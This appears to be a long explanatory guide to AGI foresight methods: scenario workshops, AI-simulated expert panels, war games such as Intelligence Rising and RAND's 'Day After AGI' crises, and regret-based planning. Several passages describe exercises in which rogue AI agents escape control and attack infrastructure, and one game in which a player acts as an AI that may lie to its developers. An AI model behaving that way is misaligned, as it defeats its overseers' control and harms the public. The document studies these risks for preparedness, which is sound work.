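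A senior or technically fluent person can take over the discussion without being rude. Signs of this include others starting their remarks with "as she said", or objections on the private sheets that nobody raises aloud. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) lists the influence of dominant individuals among the known weaknesses of human panels. The facilitator can ask the most senior person to speak last. The facilitator can also read out an anonymous objection and have the group answer it before anyone asks who wrote it. A minister's adviser may not realise that her passing remarks sound like instructions, so it is worth warning her beforehand.

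Some participants advocate their employer's position. A sign of this is that they recommend the same remedy in every scenario. An AI company's employee might recommend wider access to AI tools whether progress is slow or fast, while a training provider might recommend more courses. Accusing them of bias would only make them defensive, and their recommendations may be right. The facilitator can instead ask each of them to describe a future in which their employer's approach turned out badly, including the early evidence that it was failing. If someone can't do this, the group has reason to give their advice less weight.

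Officials often can't judge technical claims, so they go quiet, copy down what the engineer said, or ask which expert is right. Suppose an engineer says that AI agents will run a payroll department by 2029. The facilitator can ask what agents do in payroll departments now, how often they make mistakes, who measured it, and which part of the claim is a prediction. A technologist who doubts the claim can then summarize the engineer's reasoning, and object only once the engineer accepts the summary. The officials still may not know who is right, but they will know what the experts disagree about and can test their plan against both answers. Technologists need the same help when someone says a law would take four years to pass.

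Participants sometimes laugh at the idea of AI escaping human control and change the subject. Duvenaud thinks experts speculate too little, perhaps because speculation looks amateurish. In other workshops, every conversation ends in extinction or limitless wealth, and nobody discusses training. Both problems call for a fixed 30-minute slot in which one group writes down the events that would lead to an extreme outcome and marks the first one that the ministry could notice or influence. If the outcome would make the training decision irrelevant, the organizers should say so in the report and recommend a separate exercise for the people who could do something about it.

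The last problem arises after the workshop, when the draft report uses phrases such as "participants recognised the need for flexibility", gives no numbers, and omits the dissenters' objections. Ross and Ross note that human panels rarely document dissent. Duvenaud had a related worry about his own event. He hoped it would show that there was still basically no plan for a world with AGI, but feared it would instead make experts seem to be calmly handling the situation. A better report would say: "Eleven of 16 preferred two-year funding. Four of the other five thought that colleges would not hire good teachers on two-year contracts." A minister can act on that, for instance by asking the colleges whether they would.

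### "Suppose it has happened"

Many of these arguments become easier when the facilitator asks people to suppose that an event has happened. A labour economist who doubts that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030 can still say what employers would do in the first year if it could, and if it cost a tenth of a clerk's wage. She knows how firms behaved when other kinds of labour became cheap. People who expect AI to advance that quickly can likewise suppose that progress stops next year.

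The method fails if the supposition is too vague. If the facilitator says only "Suppose AGI has arrived", the economist has to guess whether anyone is using it. "AGI is not a milestone", an essay that Machine Learning Times carried, argues that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would not be actionable. That is a fair objection for the education ministry, so the facilitator should specify how many employers use the system and what they use it for.

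It also fails when the consequences depend on how the event came about. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, some researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while others saw large obstacles, and one thought it would take a "quantum leap". If the facilitator asks the doubters to suppose that AI research is now automated, they will want to know which obstacle disappeared. A new learning method that anyone can copy would have different consequences from one that needs a vast data centre. The facilitator should either name the cause or ask the question twice, with a different cause each time.

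Some people find it hard to pretend. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues surveyed participants in a Swedish scenario workshop, and one recalled that it was difficult to set aside personal opinions. Others may come to think a future is likely because they have spent the afternoon imagining it. Organizers can detect this by having participants record the event's probability on their private sheets in the morning and again at the end. A large rise without new evidence is a reason to use the morning's figures.

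Supposing cannot settle whether to pay for an expensive programme, either, since that still depends on how likely the event is.

### Using AI to draft scenarios or stand in for experts

The Swedish workshop also tested whether AI could write the scenarios. Ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company met to discuss the future of recycling. They split into two groups, and each group first read and discussed a ready-made scenario. Each group then chose one outcome for each of seven themes, such as who handles the waste and how much energy costs. While the managers attended a presentation, the facilitator turned their choices into prompts for ChatGPT 3.5 and refined the drafts it wrote. The groups then discussed what each future would mean for the company.

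Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.3 to the statement that ChatGPT had added value and 3.8 to the statement that creating a scenario gave them a feeling of ownership. Persson and colleagues had no comparison group, so the managers might have felt the same about scenarios that a person had drafted.

Half of the six respondents thought the scenario they had helped create best captured the future. Persson and colleagues take this as a sign that creating a scenario doesn't bias people towards it. But with four scenarios, people choosing at random would have picked their own only a quarter of the time. With so few respondents, the result is hardly evidence either way.

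An AI draft can change what a group chose. One group chose a future with increased recycling, in which materials are "recycled to the greatest extent possible". The published scenario describes reduced recycling efficiency and adds a race to extract the last valuable raw materials, which was not in the prompt. ChatGPT also presented some trends as good that participants considered bad. This led to a useful discussion, but only because the participants noticed. Current models write much better drafts, which may make such changes harder to spot. After any AI drafting, the group should mark each sentence as something it chose, something that follows from its choices, or something the model added.

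Ross and Ross went further and replaced the experts with a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played a panel of five specialists on Germany's energy transition to 2050. The specialists covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. The panel chose 15 factors with three possible states each, then scored, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another.

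A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total score, given the states of all the others. The same check would work for AI scenarios. Suppose a scenario combines very capable AI, strict regulation and high adoption. The group scores the influence of capable AI as +2 on high adoption and −2 on low adoption, and the influence of strict regulation as −1 on high and +1 on low. High adoption fits because it totals +1, while low adoption totals −1. If the scores for strict regulation were −3 and +3 instead, the totals would be −1 and +1, and the scenario would contradict the group's scores.

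Using AI for the scoring saves time. Fifteen factors form 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs, and each pair needs nine scores, or 1,890 in total. A human panel would need 63 hours at two minutes per score. The model also gave a confidence level for each score, and a computer simulated many futures, varying the less certain scores more widely. Another simulated panel, of stakeholders, then selected a preferred pathway. Ross and Ross kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words, so a reader can look up the stated reason for any score.

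However, one model wrote all five specialists' parts. It was instructed to make them argue and not agree too quickly, but also to produce a single consensus answer on every item. The characters share the model's training data and blind spots, so their agreement gives a planner very little extra reason for confidence, unlike agreement among five people with different careers. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts, which would help somewhat, though models often learn from much of the same text. The consistency check doesn't solve this problem, because it compares the scores only with one another.

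Neither study shows that AI can anticipate the effects of AGI or replace people who disagree about it. Recycling and energy have decades of records on costs, demand and public behaviour, whereas what a model has learned about AGI comes largely from forecasts, company statements and fiction. A simulated "AGI researcher" may therefore repeat the most common opinions in that material. The model's developer may also have a stake in the answer. A real official might reveal that her department has no spare staff, which a simulated one cannot do.

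AI is more useful before and between the sessions. A week before the workshop, the organiser can give the private sheet to several models, each playing a different participant, to find ambiguous questions and missing arguments. During the lunch break, a model can draft a scenario from outcomes the group has chosen. The report should label anything AI wrote, and the vote counts should include only the people in the room.

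## Role-play exercises on AGI races and crises

In a tabletop exercise, participants act as decision-makers in an unfolding scenario while a facilitator runs the session. If an official says her ministry would shut down a dangerous AI system, another player can ask which law allows that, and she has ten minutes to answer before the situation gets worse. In a scenario workshop, the discussion can move on without an answer. Most of these exercises deal either with a race between countries and companies to build AGI or with a crisis that an advanced system causes.

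### From the opening situation to the debrief

The organiser gives each player or team a role, such as finance minister or head of an AI company, with a short brief on what that person controls and wants. Briefs can contain secrets. If only the company team knows that its newest model failed a safety test, the government team will have to ask the right question to find out.

The facilitator then describes the opening situation, which should give players enough to act on but leave out what real leaders wouldn't know yet. A crisis exercise might open after banks in three countries have stopped processing payments. The attackers are changing their methods within minutes of each repair, and an AI company can't account for one of its research models.

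Next, the players make their moves. Members of a crisis committee can do this openly, because a real committee would talk in one room. Rivals should usually write their moves down so the facilitator can reveal them all at once. If two teams have promised each other to pause their research, each must then choose its move without knowing whether the other has kept its word.

After players choose their moves, someone has to decide the results, which game designers call adjudication. The facilitator can rule on each move or roll dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) also describes matrix games, in which a table helps to weigh each move by the resources that a team holds or commits to it. Some organisers appoint a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is adjudication, so that players don't suspect the facilitator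 of steering the game. In the simplest exercises, the designers have written the next event in advance, and it happens whatever the players do.

The facilitator announces the results, moves the clock forward by an hour to several years, and starts the next turn from the new situation. After the last turn, the players leave their roles for a debrief. They discuss which decisions mattered, what they would do differently, and what they needed but didn't have. They also reveal secrets they kept during the game. For example, the company team may admit that it would have disclosed the failed safety test if anyone had asked.

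Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish three kinds of exercise, which vary greatly in size. Decision games last an hour or two and often need no adjudication. Tabletop exercises take longer to prepare and play. Full-scale war games can run for more than a week, after months or even a year of planning. They give the most detailed results, but few organisations that plan for AGI could spare the people to run one.

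### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to advanced AI. It grew out of an unstructured role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in July 2017. In late summer 2019 they spent five days turning it into a game with rules.

Two of the four teams represent states, usually the United States and China, and the other two represent technology companies, such as Google's parent company Alphabet and its Chinese rival Tencent. Each team has scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. The teams also explore a technology tree, a diagram of the basic research and applications that lead to advanced AI. The tree shows which of these a team must develop before it can work on others.

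In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. The limit of two actions makes attention scarce, as it is for real leaders.

In an invented turn from the middle of a game, the teams might write down these moves:

| Team | Two policy actions | Research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Restrict chip exports to China; offer Alphabet subsidised computing power in return for safety inspections | AI for cyberdefence |
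| China | Propose a joint safety institute to the Americans; secretly try to steal Alphabet's best model | Systems that can plan months ahead |
| Alphabet | Accept inspections if the subsidy is large enough; hire Tencent's leading researchers | Systems that can plan months ahead |
| Tencent | Release a model for anyone to download; ask Beijing for protection from foreign recruiters | Cheaper training |

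No team sees another's moves until the facilitator resolves them all together. The export restrictions might reduce China's budget by one point. For the theft, the facilitator might compare the two teams' cyber power and decide that China needs 7 or more on a ten-sided die, a 40% chance. If the facilitator then rolls an 8, China gets the model, and Alphabet may or may not learn of the theft.

The American team doesn't answer the proposal for a safety institute. It might have liked the idea, but it had already used both its actions. A Chinese player who doesn't know that could easily read the silence as a refusal and become less willing to cooperate in the next turn.

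Meanwhile, Alphabet's research has unlocked long-term planning, the last step before AGI in the exercise's fictional technology tree. Alphabet must soon decide whether to deploy an AGI it has barely tested, without knowing that China is just as close to AGI.

In one version of the exercise, a team wins if it safely develops AGI, or a collection of specialised AI services with a comparable effect on the world. It also wins if any of its four scores stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops either technology without enough safety work.

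### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. Their evidence comes from the three senior facilitators. An expert in systematic methods for drawing out judgements asked them about recurring storylines and player behaviour, what policymakers should know about AI over the next ten years, and how running the game had changed their own views.

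The players acted as government leaders and company executives, as Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes. At least some organisers invited people for their experience in developing or regulating AI, so many players probably knew more about AI than the average politician. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the question of what those players learned for later work.

Several patterns recurred. Races made the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. The interests of companies and governments were hard to align. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a lead in AI is of little use if a rival can steal the technology. Unexpected crises could also change the direction of a game.

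Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024) report that in an earlier version of the study, when teams made the final decision on deploying the most advanced AI, none chose to delay because of imminent safety concerns. Yet pausing earlier in the game was often associated with better outcomes.

The two findings are compatible because even a team that cares only about safety may have a reason to deploy. For example, a team's AGI might have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if deployed now and a 2% chance after another turn of testing. If the team waits, a rival has a 50% chance of deploying first, with a system that has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Assuming that the first deployment ends the race, the total risk of waiting is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%, slightly higher than the risk of deploying at once. An agreement with reliable inspections might reduce the chance that the rival goes first to 10%.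 The risk of waiting would then be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%, making it safer to wait. Teams need several turns to build such an agreement, which may be why early pauses helped and late ones didn't happen.

Teams that paused early may already have trusted one another, and that trust could have led to both the pause and the good ending. The facilitators may also have expected pauses to help and unintentionally ruled accordingly. Forty-three games recalled from memory aren't enough to distinguish these explanations from a real effect of pausing.

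Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the game's main limits. They designed it primarily for teaching, and one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. They present their findings as insights about a simulated environment. Supply chains and cybersecurity often come up, but players focus on strategy and have no time to examine them closely, so a finding that cybersecurity is critical can't help a company choose which defences to buy.

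An online version of the game began testing in April 2020, and in-person games resumed in 2022. The setting could affect diplomacy in particular. In person, everyone can see the American and Chinese players go into the corridor together, and a Tencent player can interrupt them. Online, two teams can talk without anyone noticing, but they have to arrange a call first, so they may have fewer of the casual conversations in which people discover that they could make a deal. An organiser who cares about negotiation should hold the game in person if possible, and should avoid comparing the number of agreements between online and in-person games.

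The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they thought realistic, which gets players to advanced AI within an afternoon, but Avin and colleagues found that this pace was close to what happened. This counts in the game's favour because it shows that players weren't wasting their time on an absurdly fast future, but it is little evidence of whether the game is right about how governments negotiate or how often thefts succeed.

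### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND's "Day After AGI" games are shorter and put a single group under pressure. They start from the premise that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for Congress to legislate for most of them in advance. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect American policy to develop mainly through crises, so they want to know what officials would wish they had prepared.

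A typical game has 10 to 16 players and lasts two hours. In many of the games, players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players represent their departments' interests but don't have to imitate real office-holders. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. Then they receive worse or unexpected news and discuss it again. At the end they reconsider their first recommendations. Nobody has to prepare, which makes it easier to repeat a game with different people.

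Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year or so, with more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The main series are:

| Scenario or series | Games | What the players faced |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A huge cyberattack that turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China announces a $200 billion plan to reach AGI within a year, and an American company says it already has AGI |
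| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI system closes the gaps that let American spies into Chinese networks, and cyberattacks follow |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | AI disrupts the economy and society faster than institutions can respond |
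| European series | 17 | Various crises, in games with a European location or scenario |

These numbers shouldn't be added up, because the reports overlap. For example, another RAND report covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, and one of its five scenarios, Business and Civil Society, also appears in the economic and societal report.

Robot Insurgency is an exercise about losing control of AI. In the first turn, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories.

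The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's close cooperation within days to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly seek while mobilising against China.

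Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to attribute AI-enabled attacks quickly. This is sensible, but the designers had withheld the attacker's identity and invited players to discuss it, so attribution was bound to come up. The players' list of robust options, which would help against at least the attackers they considered, is more informative. The options were to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

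**Economic and societal disruption.** Players in the 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026 included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that players in nearly every game expected AGI to displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. They also noticed that if AI lets companies produce more with fewer employees, income tax revenue falls just as more people need support.

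Players found no good answer to competition with China, since faster adoption of AI could worsen unrest at home and slower adoption could cost the United States economic and political influence. RAND recommends emergency payments that lawmakers authorise in advance, to start when job losses pass a threshold. The players' agreement suggests that people who know the existing schemes don't trust them to cope with mass unemployment caused by AGI, but it is not evidence that AGI will cause mass unemployment, because the players began with a crisis in progress.

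**Cyber conflict.** *Cyber Surprise* produced perhaps the most worrying behaviour. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players in its six 2025 sessions wanted aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting American access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some raised the idea of stealing the model. They favoured these actions even though they had little reliable intelligence about what the system could do and couldn't be sure that China had launched the attacks.

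However, the scenario begins with American access vanishing, which strongly suggests to participants that they will lose the chance to act if they wait. RAND could test how much this opening affects their behaviour by giving half the groups a version in which access is stable. If those groups were equally aggressive, the behaviour would be harder to attribute to the script.

Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven games in which China uses an influence campaign to exploit anger over AI job losses and safety, then turns to physical attacks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond. Players also saw that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies.

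RAND's description of the players mentions former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers, but no state or local officials. A governor's emergency manager might have confirmed the gap or explained that her state already has a procedure for it. RAND also reports that hostile propaganda succeeds because its targets already distrust the government and AI companies. That may be true, but it is the players' theory, which the game did not test because none of them was a target of the propaganda.

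In Two Moonshots, players wanted a credible way to check a company's claim that it had built AGI and an established way for the government to deal with leading AI companies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises on AI-generated biological threats with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts.

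RAND held the 17 European games between October 2025 and February 2026 to identify the issues players thought Europe would face and the capabilities and procedures it would need. A separate series makes sense because a plan for the American president may not work in Europe. European governments share some powers with the EU and keep others, and most of the leading AI companies are outside their jurisdiction.

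### Longer games and company exercises

A two-hour crisis exercise leaves out the slower part of AGI's effect on world politics, in which countries decide how to use the technology and their neighbours react. RAND designed another game, Tsunami, to cover this period. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes players as national leaders who have to develop AGI and integrate it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Tsunami makes deployment a separate political problem. A country could win a race to build AGI and then fall behind because its voters, army or industries refuse to use it, and a game that ends with the first AGI would not show this.

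The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, runs a several-hour exercise whose scenario begins shortly before AI systems automate most AI research. As participants describe it, some players lead governments and AI companies, and one plays the AI systems. The others have to decide how much to trust an AI whose goals may differ from what its developers intended.

Having a person play the AI addresses a gap in Robot Insurgency, where the rogue agents never communicated and players could only guess at their motives. The company team can question the AI, bargain with it or fail to notice that it is lying. Such a game can show how easily a busy executive might accept a reassuring answer, but not how a real AI would behave, because the player brings human motives and a human's idea of what a scheming machine would do.

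AI companies have also begun to rehearse disasters. An October 2026 Axios story, also published by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), described executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately working through the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. They thought a cyberattack was most likely, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. It might start with a swarm of AI agents escaping a company's internal tests, or with someone misusing a model already available.

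Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare, but said it didn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* relies on the same Axios reporting, so it isn't separate confirmation.

Axios did not describe the exercises' roles, rules or results, so they may be anything from conversations to full tabletop exercises. It did report that the planning focuses on educating members of Congress and that executives want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. A company has every right to prepare for that, but the public has a greater interest in whether the company can stop its model and whom it would call first.

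RAND's players repeatedly found that they would need private companies' help to shut down particular systems and to analyse a rogue model quickly. If officials and companies rehearse separately, each can assume that the other will be ready. A joint exercise could start with a government official calling the company's real emergency number.

### What a pattern across games proves

No team delayed deployment in any of the 43 games, but this is limited evidence of how leaders would behave, even if each game is treated as a small experiment. If each game offered one clear chance to delay and the games were independent, a true delay rate of about 7% would still produce no delays roughly one time in twenty. The games were also not fully independent, because they shared a small group of facilitators and much the same rules.

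A larger problem is that the players weren't the leaders they portrayed. A policy researcher who plays China's president faces no rivals in the Communist Party, and nobody dies if she gets it wrong. She may take risks because a dramatic ending is more fun, but she may also be more careful than a real leader because she has come to an event about the dangers of AI. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

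Real executives have at least spoken differently from the players. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have all agreed that safety requires a slowdown, although it is unclear what their companies have done to slow down. Agreeing does not commit them to act, and players in Intelligence Rising could also promise restraint and then deploy.

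The mix of players varied widely across the four runs of Robot Insurgency. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the other 33. Officials filled all 11 places in one run, while in another, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. An issue that both groups raised probably doesn't depend on who was playing. If an issue came up in only some of the games, as the public's reaction did in two of the four, readers would need to know which ones.

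Designers also build their assumptions into the game. Intelligence Rising focuses on race-like conditions, so it can show how players behave in a race but not whether AGI will lead to one. A rule that rewards a three-point lead gives teams a reason to seek dominance. If the designers instead gave every team a private goal, such as keeping unemployment below 8%, some teams might lose interest in being first.

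Facilitators influence the results through their rulings. In the invented turn, China's theft had a 40% chance of success. If China tried three times, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A facilitator who thought that Alphabet had better security might require a roll of 9 or 10, which would reduce the chance to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. After enough games, the first facilitator would report that theft usually succeeds and the second that it succeeds only about half the time, solely because they had different opinions about Alphabet's security.

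A facilitator who chooses not to roll dice is still deciding what happens. In one game, Alphabet kept its work on AGI secret from the American government. The write-up called this reasonably plausible but concluded that the outcome should have depended on a dice roll.

RAND's format largely avoids this problem because the second turn doesn't depend on the players' choices, but this also means nobody finds out whether the advice would have worked. For example, a group that shuts down half the country's computers in the first turn of Robot Insurgency still faces rogue agents a week later. Analysts instead influence the results when they turn the discussion into findings. In Robot Insurgency, notetakers recorded both the needs that players stated and those that the discussion only implied. For the economic and societal games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes before people reviewed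 the result.

An organiser who wants to study behaviour should change one condition at a time. Half the groups could play a race with reliable inspections and half without them, using written odds and a white cell that doesn't know what the organiser expects. If delays occurred only in the games with inspections, that would be useful evidence of how inspections affect players like these. Few AGI exercises so far have resembled this, mainly because they had other purposes.

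### Missing authority, information and procedures

Girven says that the goal of RAND's games is preparedness, not prediction. That goal makes the games much easier to defend, because predicting how presidents behave takes many realistic games, while one unrealistic game is enough to reveal that nobody knows who can order a data centre to disconnect. Officials can then look for the answer in laws, contracts and staff lists, whether or not the rogue AI in the story was believable.

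Robot Insurgency produced several gaps of this kind:

- **Authority:** players in all four games wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. Many of the machines would belong to private companies or come from foreign manufacturers.
- **Information:** they didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted to know what a shutdown would do to the economy.
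- **Procedures:** they had no plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and turning them off, and they thought that the government hadn't done the work needed to write one.

Some gaps that players find may only be gaps in their own knowledge. A junior analyst may never have heard of a procedure that the relevant agency practises every year. After the game, somebody should therefore take each apparent gap to the official responsible and ask for the document, the legal power or the name of the person on duty. If the official can provide it, the remedy may be as simple as telling more people.

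Players also tend to ask for everything, because the game doesn't make them choose. Those in Robot Insurgency wanted shutdown switches, backup systems, rapid analysis of AI models and better attribution. They noted that the switches could threaten civil rights and might not work on a machine that an attacker already controlled. Intelligence Rising handles scarcity better by allowing only two policy actions per turn. A crisis exercise could do something similar in its last 15 minutes by giving players enough money for only two of their requests and recording which ones they give up.

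## Turning scenarios into plans and warning signs

A workshop or game produces stories, a list of gaps and usually more requests than the budget can cover. To turn these into a plan, the client has to choose an option that works across the scenarios and decide in advance which events should prompt a review of that choice.

### Scoring options against a scenario set

Suppose a government must decide how much to spend on a team that tests advanced AI systems. It can wait, build capacity in stages, or commit heavily now. Its officials score each option out of 10 in three futures, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. These futures match the trajectories that GO-Science uses to group its 2026 scenarios. The scores are invented.

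| Option | Slow | Continued | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Build capacity in stages | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Commit heavily now | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Waiting is the best option if progress slows, because the government saves money, but in a take-off it leaves nobody able to check dangerous systems. A heavy commitment prepares the government for a take-off but wastes money if progress slows.

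The officials can now calculate regret, which is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option for that scenario. The best scores for the three scenarios are 9, 7 and 8. Waiting scores 0 if AI takes off, so its regret in that scenario is 8 − 0 = 8.

| Option | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Build capacity in stages | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
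| Commit heavily now | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Staged capacity is the best option in only one of the three futures, but its worst-case regret is the lowest of any option. An official who mainly wants to avoid a bad mistake and doesn't trust anyone's probabilities would choose it.

Officials who do have probabilities can multiply each score by the chance of that future and add the results. If the chances of slow, continued and take-off progress are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, waiting gets 0.8 × 9 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.8, ahead of staged capacity (6.9) and committing heavily now (3.7). If the chances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, committing heavily now gets 7.1, ahead of staged capacity (5.6) and waiting (1.7). Staged capacity comes second both times, so it is a reasonable compromise for officials who can't agree.

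Then somebody suggests a fourth scenario, in which AI companies hire away the staff of every small public team. Waiting scores 8, because allied governments test the systems and share their results. The half-built team scores 1, because it keeps training people who leave. The large team scores 6, because it can afford to keep its staff. The regrets in this scenario are 0, 7 and 2, so the largest regrets across all four are now 8, 7 and 6, and the choice changes to committing now, even though the officials' views of the first three scenarios haven't changed and nobody had to believe that the fourth was likely.

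Whoever picks the scenarios can therefore decide the result, even by accident. A single score can also change it. If the half-built team had scored 3 in the fourth future, its largest regret would have been 5 and it would have won again.

The statistician L. J. Savage, who proposed choosing the option with the smallest worst regret, knew the rule had flaws. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) notes that the rule can give too much weight to improbable disasters and that participants can manipulate it. An organiser should at least report which scenario produces each option's largest regret. Here, that would show the officials that staged capacity has a staffing problem, which they might solve with better pay.

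### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues built a method around repairs of this kind. Robust decision making uses a computer to search for futures in which a plan fails, and people then change the plan. It works like this:

1. List the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the actions available, the ways to measure success, and the possible relationships between them.
2. Build a program that combines these into hundreds or even millions of futures.
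3. Calculate the regret of each strategy in each future, using every measure of success that the parties care about.
4. Take a promising strategy and search for the futures in which it does worst.
5. Redesign the strategy to cope with them, often by letting it adapt to new information, and search again.
6. When time or ideas run out, work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another strategy became the better bet.

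The researchers demonstrated this by asking how economies can keep growing throughout the 21st century without ruining the environment. One strategy, Slight Speed-Up, added one percentage point to the yearly rate at which pollution falls per unit of economic output. In three futures modelled on a well-known scenario set, it had little or no regret by any of four measures of human welfare. It even averted the bad outcome in the worst of the three, Barbarization. But it could fail catastrophically in a slightly different version of Barbarization, so anyone who had tested it only against the three scenarios would have trusted it too much.

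None of the 16 fixed strategies worked across the full range of futures. The researchers then tried No Increase, which set a pollution target for 2010 and adjusted policy every year to meet it. A search from 500 random starting points found its worst case, in which cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past and the target wrecked their economies. The next strategy, Safety Valve, relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost passed 1% of GDP. It did well in nearly every future, although the search found exceptions.

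AGI planners have no comparable model and no historical record to build one from. However, robust decision making depends more on considering varied futures than on predicting the future accurately. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out an important one.

A small group could do a rough version by hand. GO-Science's six uncertainties, with two outcomes each, give 2⁶ = 64 futures. Scoring three options in each future takes 192 judgements, or 6.4 hours at two minutes each. The scores would still be opinions, but the group would learn which combinations of outcomes would make its plan fail.

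The last step of the method also works on the original three-scenario example. If the officials fix the chance of continued progress at 20%, staged capacity has the highest expected score whenever the chance of take-off is between about 14% and 49%. Two advisers who put that chance at 20% and 45% would therefore both choose staged capacity, so the government can act without settling their disagreement.

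### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan and needs no computer. RAND developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, and *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) counts it among the methods that RDM draws on. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides it into five steps. The right-hand column applies them to the AI testing team.

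| Step | What planners do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Important assumptions | Find the beliefs about the future that would force a significant change of plan if they were wrong | Companies will let the team test new systems before using them widely |
| 2. Vulnerabilities | Choose a time horizon and ask what could plausibly break each assumption within it | A company uses a powerful model internally for months before release |
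| 3. Signposts | Choose events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable | A company announces that an unreleased model does much of its research |
| 4. Shaping actions | Try to stop the assumption from failing, or make it fail if that would be better | Seek a legal right to test internal models |
| 5. Hedging actions | Prepare for the failure in case it happens anyway | Set up a confidential channel for company staff to report dangers |

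Dewar and colleagues explain hedging with a picnic. Clearing a space indoors won't stop the rain, but it may save the meal.

The first step is harder than it looks, because organisations rarely write down everything they take for granted. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the most important assumptions "load-bearing". The testing team might find some of its own assumptions by asking what a new employee would need to believe for the plan to make sense.

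In the second step of the Army project, experts imagined that they had slept for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. Sixteen people started and 14 finished. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, showed which changes they thought would matter. Participants in an AGI workshop could imagine waking up in 2035 and choose ten questions to ask before deciding whether the testing team still had a purpose.

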